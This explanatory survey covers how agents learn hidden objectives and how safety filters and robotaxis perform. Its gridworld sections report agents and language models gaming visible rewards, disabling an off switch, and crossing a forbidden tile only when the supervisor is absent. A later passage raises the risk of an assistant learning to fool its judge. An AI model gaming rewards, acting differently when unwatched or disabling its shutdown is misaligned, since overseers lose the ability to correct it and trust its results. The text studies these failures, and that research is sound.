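Researchers need experiments to measure how well a particular algorithm works out what somebody wants, because proofs about hidden objectives don't show this. They choose the true objective, θ, themselves, withhold it from the agent, and use it to score the agent's behaviour. Because they know θ, they can also compute the best available policy and calculate the regret exactly, at least when the world is small enough.

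Nobody can do this calculation for a deployed system. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the "proxy gap" of a chatbot's answer as its score under the developers' true objective minus its score under the proxy, but the developers can see only the proxy score.

These experiments are good at exposing failures. An agent that can't work out what a simulated person wants on a small grid is unlikely to do so in a real kitchen. Success is weaker evidence, because the experimenters could write down every objective they tested, and people usually can't do that for what they really want. The experimenters also tend to make sure the agent can represent the true objective.

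### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind for their 2016 paper on assistance games. A robot moved around a grid with good and bad areas. The reward at each point was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on one spot on the map. The robot knew where the features were centred but not their weights, which the experimenters drew at random between −1 and 1. For the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random point and acted on its estimate of the weights.

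The experimenters compared two demonstrators on the same 500 sets of weights. The expert simply collected as much reward as possible. In the published example, it went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) lists the features along the route and φ_θ lists those that the robot would expect to see from somebody with weights θ. The first term is the reward on the route. The second is a penalty for showing the robot an unrepresentative mix of features, and η sets its size. In the example, this demonstrator visited both of the good areas.

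The main measure was regret compared with a robot that was given the weights. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones with both 3 and 10 features. They also did better on two secondary measures, one comparing the robot's estimated rewards with the true ones and the other comparing the behaviour that each would produce.

However, the three measures agreed poorly. Cronbach's α, a statistic that equals 1 when measures rise and fall together perfectly, was only 0.47, which for three standardised measures corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23. For example, suppose two spots are worth 1 and 0.9. A robot that estimates 0.5 and 0.45 is far off on both, but it still goes to the better spot and has no regret. If it instead estimated 0.94 and 0.96, it would be much closer to the true values but would go to the wrong spot. Researchers who report only how accurately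 a robot has learned the reward may therefore be measuring something quite different from how well it serves the person.

Regret after instructive demonstrations also depended on how skilled the robot assumed the demonstrator was, and it was lowest when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot learns nothing from moves it assumes are random, and if it assumes they are perfect, it can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that make the same route best. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would teach.

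### A score that the agent never sees

The navigating robot could learn from a demonstrator. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested agents that had only a flawed reward function to go on. The researchers, all of them at DeepMind, built a set of grids no larger than 10 by 10. Each grid had a visible reward function and a hidden *performance function*, which captured what the designers wanted. In several grids, the two differed:

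| Grid | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | 50 for reaching the goal, −1 per step | also −10 if the box ends up in a corner, −5 if it is against a wall |
| Absent supervisor | the same, and −30 for stepping on a certain tile while a supervisor is present | −30 for that tile whether or not the supervisor is present |
| Boat race | 3 for each arrow tile entered in the right direction | progress around the track |
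| Tomato watering | tomatoes that look watered | tomatoes that are watered |

In the first grid of *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight down earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, while a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43 of each. An agent that maximises the visible reward therefore earns 2 more visible points than it would by taking the detour, but has a regret of 8 hidden points.

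In another grid, an off switch on the direct route has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The direct route earns 42 points if the agent gets through and −100 if it gets stuck, an average of −29. A detour to a button that disables the switch always earns 38, so disabling the switch earns 67 more points of visible reward on average. The hidden score counts only runs without an interruption, and in those runs leaving the switch alone earns 4 more points than disabling it.

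Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. In all four grids in the table, both earned high visible rewards but low hidden scores. They went back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing the boat race, and put a bucket over their heads so that every tomato looked watered. A2C also learned to disable the off switch, while Rainbow ignored it, as earlier theory had predicted.

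These tests can seem unfair because an agent with a bucket on its head can't tell the bucket from a clever sprinkler. Leike and colleagues reply that designers will make such mistakes in practice, and that agents should follow the spirit of their instructions. That is a good reason to want better agents, but the objection holds for the two they tested, which had no way to learn what the designers meant. The results therefore measure how badly an agent does when it follows a bad proxy, not how well it can learn a hidden objective.

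In one grid that is also relevant to physical safety, a robot must cross an island without entering the water, and a sensor gives its distance from the shore. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after the robot had entered the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm used the distance reading, which a safety filter could have used to keep the robot out of the water from the first step. A final policy can therefore have low regret even after many physical failures during training.

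### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. These are the average scores from two of the grids:

| Model | Absent supervisor, visible | Absent supervisor, hidden | Boat race, visible | Boat race, hidden |
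|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps in the supervisor grid as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited flaws in the reward. This is doubtful, because the models took the short route over the forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was present. Taking that route every time produces an average gap of 15 points, since the visible score omits the penalty of 30 in half of the runs. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the tile when the supervisor was there.

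The boat race is also weak evidence of hacking. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned higher visible and hidden scores by completing laps. Telling the other Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task. Tomato watering fits the hacking interpretation better. GPT-5-mini's visible score was 13.3 and its hidden score was 3.4, as one would expect if it used the bucket.

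A good hidden score can be misleading too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in the off-switch grid because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect and moved directly onto it.

The evidence from training is stronger. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the two largest models earned about 22 visible points in the boat race by going back and forth, but their hidden scores were near zero out of a possible 50 or so.

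In the supervisor grid, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. An agent that always crossed the tile would lose an average of 15 points in visible penalties, so it couldn't earn more than 35 visible points. The model scored higher than that, so it seems to have learned to avoid the tile when the supervisor was present and cross it otherwise, which is the behaviour the grid was designed to detect.

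Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and training methods that gave credit to individual steps or rewarded variety. None of these fixed the problem. They think the models were competent enough to find a shortcut at once, and so never tried the safer route. They didn't test the strongest models available, and the same behavior has yet to be shown in more realistic work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* comes closer to such work by turning five of the grids into text tasks, such as migrating a database, where the agent has to discover the dangers from experience.

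### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its written reward function as evidence about the true one instead of taking it literally. A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and checks that it works in those, so the function may fail when the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain.

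To do this, it needs an assumption about how designers work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states it plainly: a designer is likely to choose a proxy that leads to high true value in the training environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an objective θ is then proportional to

(the chance that a designer with objective θ would write this proxy for the training environment) × (the prior probability of θ).

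Suppose a designer develops a delivery robot in a town with no marshes, and the robot later encounters one. The reward function's value for marshes had no effect in training, so it is not evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose also that crossing the marsh saves time worth 2 points, and the marsh itself could be worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability.

| What the robot does | Marsh worth −10 | Marsh worth 0 | Marsh worth 10 | Average value |
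|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | −8 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Goes round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises average value crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot risk-averse. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this. One is to maximise the worst-case reward, which makes the robot go round.

This caution doesn't follow from the regret standard. The worst-case regret is 12 for going round, because the marsh might be very good, and 8 for crossing. A robot that minimises worst-case regret would therefore cross too. If the designer assumes that marshes can't be good, all three rules make the robot go round. So either the designer adds the caution separately, as with a physical constraint, or it comes from a prior belief that unfamiliar things are more likely to be bad than good.

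Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report experiments suggesting that the method can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. Leike and colleagues call the results promising but note that they come from toy problems and that a risk-averse agent might miss nearly optimal solutions.

The method also needs designers who can write a decent proxy for the training environment, which often takes many rounds of adjustment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, and their method infers a common objective from all of them. They tested this with users on grid and motion-planning tasks.

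### Mistaking a means for an end

People's choices can mislead an agent as badly as a designer's reward function can. If a person chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm an assistant can do by confusing these two cases. The paper analyses a three-state world mathematically rather than training an agent, but the true objective is fixed and hidden, as in the experiments.

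The following story has the same structure. A person loves concerts, which are worth 100 points, and dislikes queueing for them, which is worth -1. Other days are worth 0. She waits an average of 98 days for a chance to queue, then queues for a day and spends a day at the concert. The best policy is to take every chance, which gives her 99 points per 100 days, or about 1 a day.

Now suppose her assistant's proxy gives 5 points a day for queueing because queues lead to concerts. Going to concerts earns only 1.05 proxy points a day, so the assistant keeps her in the queue forever. She loses 1 point a day, the worst possible result, and the regret is about 2 points a day.

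A much smaller error would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues describe a proxy that confuses means and ends as

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where a state's value includes everything it is expected to lead to, measured relative to the best long-run average. In the concert example, a β of 2.1% is enough to keep the person queueing forever.

A common way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. Developers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and assume that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. But people may prefer a clip because it ends somewhere promising. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, single-step clips teach the agent the value function instead of the reward, however much data the developers collect. Longer clips teach it a mixture of the two.

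The severe failure requires highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often, and unpleasant states on the way to them where it can stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that the failure occurs for the three-state world only, although their result about single-step clips applies more widely. They also accept that real proxies are unlikely to match their formula exactly.

### Building a house with a person

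Most experiments with assistance games have used tiny worlds with few possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025) used a much larger world based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an AI assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 objectives in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

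Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated person. The assistant contributed nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. With several changes to the training, it built 7% of the house. One change rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

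Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Before each action, the assistant does the following:

1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
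2. The search simulates many sequences of moves, drawing the person's moves from the network's predictions.
3. It scores each simulated move by its average reward under the network's estimate of the plan.
4. The assistant chooses the action that the search has favoured most.

For example, if the network gives an 80% probability that a stone block belongs in an empty space, placing one earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40% it earns −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. The trainers use the known plans of the training houses to improve the network's predictions, then test the assistant on houses that weren't used in training.

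With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 80% of the house, up from 71%, and the person's building actions fell from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report regret, but no pair could complete more than the whole house, so this pair was at most about 20 percentage points short of the best possible result.

#### Simulating the person

An assistant that trains with a simulated person may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players with real ones. After five minutes, the simulated players that built as efficiently as possible had completed 96% or 97% of a house on average, while people had completed 42%. Those that only imitated people built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best simulated players combined imitation with some planning, and one of these reached 44%.

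The assistants trained with the efficient programs did worst when tested with the other simulations. This is consistent with the 2016 navigation experiment, where robots that expected perfect behaviour learned badly. The imitation data came from only five people playing 18 games, so designers may not need a huge amount of data to do better than assuming that people are rational, at least for a task this structured.

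#### Comparison with standard training

Laidlaw and colleagues also built assistants using versions of the first two stages of chatbot training. In *pretraining*, the assistant learned to predict what people would do without seeing the plan. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. They tested each one with the best simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
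|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out the final stage of most chatbot training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that single moves in this game would be hard to rate, since more than half are just steps in some direction. That is a fair reason, but without this stage the experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat the full method.

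#### The study with people

Sixteen people then played the game. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They weren't told which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

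This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people, but several features of the task made this easier. The experimenters gave each player a house plan, so the player knew the objective exactly and it never changed. The assistant had trained on similar houses. Players could also undo almost any mistake by breaking a block, so the study can't show how such an assistant would behave where mistakes can't be undone.

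The shared reward also leaves out the person's effort. A correct block earns the same point whoever places it, so the objective the assistant was trying to maximise doesn't include the study's main practical benefit, which was that the person took fewer building actions. Judging the assistant by that objective alone would have missed this benefit, even though the researchers wrote the objective themselves.

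Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and nothing to gain by fooling the simulated user. But the judge's score would still be a proxy, so the assistant could learn to fool the judge instead.

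## Experiments that extend the unsafe set beyond collisions

Engineers who work with constraints have run their own experiments, mainly to answer the criticism that an unsafe set covers only collisions. They usually have the robot learn the set from people's judgements. This lets a filter prevent more kinds of harm, but it also makes the unsafe set partly a hidden objective.

### Hazards that positions don't reveal

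A robot can give a one-year-old a whole blueberry, or drape a blanket over a space heater, without bumping into anyone or dropping anything, but the child may choke and the blanket may catch fire. Sinha and colleagues use these examples to explain semantic safety. To recognize the danger, the robot has to know that people eat blueberries and that heaters get hot, which it can't work out from distances and forces.

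They place physical and semantic hazards on a spectrum with two axes. One axis is how much the danger depends on context. Turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but may be dangerous at other times. The other axis is how long the harm takes to arrive. A collision does damage at once, while a blanket may lie on a heater for some time before it burns. Their taxonomy has a separate category for misalignment, in which a robot violates people's values although the user meant no harm, for example by picking up a bag of crisps so forcefully that it crushes them. A third category covers people who misuse or attack robots.

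Nobody can list every semantic hazard, but large AI models may already be able to identify many of them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) test this with the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions and draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also generated "constitutions", written rules for robots, from real-world data. The highest alignment rate they report is 84.3%. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models can identify hazards such as a box that may be too heavy to lift or a robot handing hot coffee to a child.

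A model can answer such questions correctly and still direct a robot badly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) therefore introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct a robot's actions. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the tests cover enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking people for clarification. Google says Gemini Robotics ER 2, which it released the same month, beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google also says the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and restarted it once the area was clear, though a simple proximity sensor could also have stopped the robot. These are a developer's claims about its own product.

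### Learning an unsafe set from pictures

Knowing that a spill is bad doesn't tell a robot how to prevent one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply the reachability method to failures that people can recognise in a picture but can't easily describe in equations. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network called a *world model* learns to compress camera images into a list of numbers, z, and to predict how z changes when the robot acts.
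2. A classifier learns from labelled images to give a positive score ℓ(z) to acceptable states and a negative score to failures.
3. A reinforcement learning program estimates the smallest margin that the robot will have if it does its best to avoid failure, using the world model's predictions in place of the real world.
4. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and substitutes an evasive one if the margin would be too small.

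The third step approximates the solution of

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) },

where a is an action and z′ the predicted next state. This is almost the same equation that engineers use for collisions, except that it averages over possible next states instead of taking the worst one.

The first test was a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. From 250 starting states in which escape was possible, the learned filter kept the car safe in 240. A similar filter that knew the car's exact position kept it safe in 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states that needed a right turn as if escape were impossible.

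Nakamura and colleagues then gave a real robot arm an open bag of Skittles and labelled the images in which sweets had spilled. One controller had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, because its demonstrators had used a sealed bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. The filter didn't hinder a better controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

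The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the robot detected the resemblance between the bags but mispredicted how the M&M's bags would move.

### Safe but unfinished

In another of their experiments, a simulated robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a ban on contact would have been the wrong constraint. They ran each controller from 50 random starting positions:

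| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Learned safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Filter with a risk threshold of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter with a risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |

The last two rows use a rival method, which blocks actions whose estimated risk of a violation is above a threshold. The stricter version's violation rate was 22%, close to the learned filter's 20%, but it lifted the block in only 4 runs, compared with 40 for the learned filter. Nakamura and colleagues call the runs in the last column *incomplete*. These runs matter because a switched-off robot would have no violations but would leave every run incomplete.

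How much the failures matter depends on the person's objective. If a lifted block is worth 1 point and a fallen one loses c points, the learned filter averages 0.8 − 0.2c. That is better than the other three controllers for any positive c, but worse than a switched-off robot if c is above 4. A 20% failure rate may be fine for toy blocks, but probably not for glass vases. With only 50 runs per controller, chance could account for some of the difference between 36% and 20%.

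Many guardrails for language models check the model's output and refuse to continue if it looks dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that an AI agent driving a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to steer. They built a filter for language-model agents, of the kind Bajcsy and Fisac had proposed. The filter is a small language model that learns to recognise when failure is approaching and to choose a recovery. It learns from outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than from the wording of the output.

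In a driving simulation, the agent read a description of the road and chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. These are the results when each model controlled the car throughout:

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's recovery policy | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| A policy that knew the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |

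Pandya and colleagues didn't test a language model that reasons at length. They also used the filter to supervise three other agents, and it produced the highest success rate for each. A guardrail that could only refuse had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended when it stopped the agent, but it didn't raise the agents' success rate. Adding a good recovery policy didn't help much, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable.

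The new filter correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but it rejected only 56% of those from which the policy would fail. This is a worrying weakness, because a safety filter should err toward rejecting safe actions rather than approving unsafe ones.

In a second task, the filter advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The success rate of a driver who listened only to urgent advice rose less, from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers told the filter which manoeuvre was correct, so the task tested how well it could persuade a driver rather than its ability to choose the manoeuvre.

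The third task was to keep an online shopping cart under a budget of $50, with limited chances to remove items. The filter and GPT-4o each succeeded with 7 of 8 carts. Success required only a total under $50, so an empty cart would have passed, as would one that kept the biscuits and dropped the baby milk. The budget is easy to specify, but choosing what to remove requires some idea of what the person wants.

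#### Offering a different goal

A robot that can't safely do what somebody asks can also suggest something else. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, apply a safety filter to goals instead of actions. If the robot would probably drop the red bowl, it offers the brown one and waits for the person to agree. It looks for the goal g that minimises

the difference between g and the request, given the person's purpose θ,

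subject to the condition that the robot can reach g without a failure on the way. The constraint determines which goals the robot may suggest, and its estimate of what the person wants determines which one it suggests. The condition also requires the robot to finish, so incompletion counts as a failure.

Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on the person's purpose. Somebody who wants to drink soup may accept a brown bowl instead of a red one, while somebody sorting a kitchen by colour would probably prefer a red mug. Jeong and colleagues compared the robot's suggestions with alternatives that 20 people had called acceptable. When the robot couldn't safely lift the red bowl, a simple comparison of the objects' descriptions gave an acceptable suggestion only 2% of the time for soup and 10% for sorting. GPT-4o and a measure trained on simulated preferences did much better. For one request,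 35% of the people wanted neither of the alternatives, so the robot was right to ask before acting.

The robot's predictions of its own abilities were less reliable. In simulated lifting tasks near the boundary between success and failure, it predicted the outcome correctly about 75% of the time. In 13% of cases, it predicted success but failed.

### Degrees of risk

A yes-or-no label treats spilling one Skittle and spilling the whole bag as the same failure. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, instead estimate a degree of risk that depends on which two objects are involved and how far apart they are. They calculate the *viability* of a distance d as

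(how often the objects are closer than d in videos of safe handling) × (the prior probability that the pair is safe).

Risk rises as viability falls. Suppose that in the videos, a cup is within 20 cm of a laptop 5% of the time and within 60 cm 80% of the time. If the prior probability is 0.5, viability is 0.025 at 20 cm and 0.4 at 60 cm. (This leaves out a correction that Chen and colleagues add to keep the robot from being too cautious.)

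The first factor came from seven short videos in which one person moved objects around a table. The second came from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 to 5. Unlike the Skittles filter, this method needs no recordings of accidents, so nobody has to stage dangerous situations to train it. Without unsafe examples, however, it can only rank situations by how likely harm is, not calculate the true probability. The ranking also assumes that only safety and the task affect how far apart objects tend to be.

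Chen and colleagues asked 17 people to rank videos of a cup moving through two scenes by risk. In both scenes, the method's choices of least and most risky video matched the people's, while those of leading language models often differed. The test was small, and the language models saw only the first and last images of each video.

In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky its movements looked. The planner that used the risk estimates received the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a human operator and 13 and 14 for two learned controllers. With second-best ratings included, the planner had 196 and the human operator 191. The raters judged only risk, so they had no reason to give the planner a worse rating for taking a long detour.

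To plan these movements, Chen and colleagues chose a minimum viability of 0.1 and kept the robot at least the corresponding distance from each object. This threshold turned the ranking back into an unsafe set whose boundary depends on the chosen value.

### A learned unsafe set as a hidden objective

Engineers who forbid contact with a person state the constraint themselves, but a robot that learns what to avoid from labels, videos or a language model's outputs has to estimate a true boundary that people know, at least implicitly. A robot learning θ is in the same position.

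The experiments differ in how much of the objective is hidden. Whether a sweet has left the bag is a matter of fact, and the researchers had already decided that spills mattered, so the robot only had to learn to recognise and predict them. How close a cup should come to a laptop depends much more on what people prefer. Sinha and colleagues count crushed crisps as misalignment, while Nakamura and colleagues treat spilled sweets as a safety failure, although in both cases a person wants her snack intact and no physical difference requires separate categories.

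A learned unsafe set therefore shares problems with learned rewards. The labels may reflect one person's tolerance and not another's. For example, peanuts that one guest enjoys may seriously endanger another. A classifier with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare situations, as in the mismatch that Fluri and colleagues studied. A planner trained with the filter in place may also learn to exploit the filter's mistakes.

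Yes-or-no judgements are still less work for people than a full ranking. A person can label ten outcomes with ten answers, but putting them in order can take 22 pairwise comparisons, and the order doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next.

The filter also takes priority over the task. In the block experiment, the unfiltered controller had learned with a penalty for knocking blocks over, yet it knocked them over in 36% of runs. A filter applies its constraint regardless of the reward for lifting the block, but it does so even when the learned set is wrong. If the classifier wrongly marks handing over an asthma inhaler as unsafe, the filter will stop the robot from doing it, however badly the person needs the inhaler.

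The experiments preserve worst-case reasoning, the other main feature of the physical standard, less well. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of leaving a safety margin of 1 and a 1% chance of leaving a margin of −1. The average margin is 0.98, far above the cut-off of 0.4 in the block experiment, so the learned filter allows the action. A robust filter would forbid it because the worst result is a failure. Nakamura and colleagues say designers could use the worst of several predictions instead, but that would still cover only outcomes the world model can predict.

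Learning the unsafe set also changes the guarantee. The proof for a hand-written set holds as long as the model of motion and disturbances is right, but with a learned set, the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V may all be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues accept that their implementation has no formal assurances. They say that even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. Testing can provide statistical evidence instead, but showing with 95% confidence that spills happen less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a spill, and results from tests with Skittles might not hold for M&M's.

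Engineers can keep the original proof for the constraints they wrote by hand. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. If every action must pass through a hand-written collision filter last, the filter's proof holds even when the learned layers are wrong.

Such layers can conflict, because a robot that can avoid either of two failures may not be able to avoid both. A robot carrying coffee past a child might have to either stop suddenly and spill it or keep moving smoothly and hit the child. The collision filter would make it stop. That is probably right if the coffee is cold, but if it is scalding and would land on the child, a light bump may do less harm.

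## What deployed systems show

The best records of what goes wrong outside the laboratory come from driverless taxis (robotaxis). American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate its crash rates.

### Crashes per mile

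By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from its published rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
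| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 9 crashes, is 85% below the human figure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles. Fatal crashes are rarer, and the safety engineer Phil Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that comparing their rates can take years of driving.

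Some of Waymo's choices affect the result. About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police data on human drivers count crashes the same way. If a Waymo car made another driver swerve into a lamp post, the table would not include the crash.

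The human benchmark also excludes freeways, and a comparison on city streets can't reveal faults in freeway driving. In June 2026, NHTSA announced a recall because Waymo's software could let a car drive into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of crash reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 driverless Waymo crashes met that test in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

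The two studies differ most in Austin, where IIHS found 4% more reportable crashes than for human drivers and Waymo claims 84% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS sample there was small. The gap is also wide in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and use different benchmarks. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busy areas generally have more crashes. The IIHS study uses one average for the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

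Empty cars further complicate the comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, finds that about half of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of similar crashes between human drivers. When the robotaxi had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity, a reduction in injuries that does not come from better driving.

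These are averages, while the physical standard requires a car never to enter the unsafe set. Waymo's cars have entered it many times, although often because somebody else hit them. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one. Human drivers hit and are hit about equally often. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, most of the driverless cars in those crashes would not be at fault, but all of them would have violated a rule against any contact.

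### Pulling over with a person under the car

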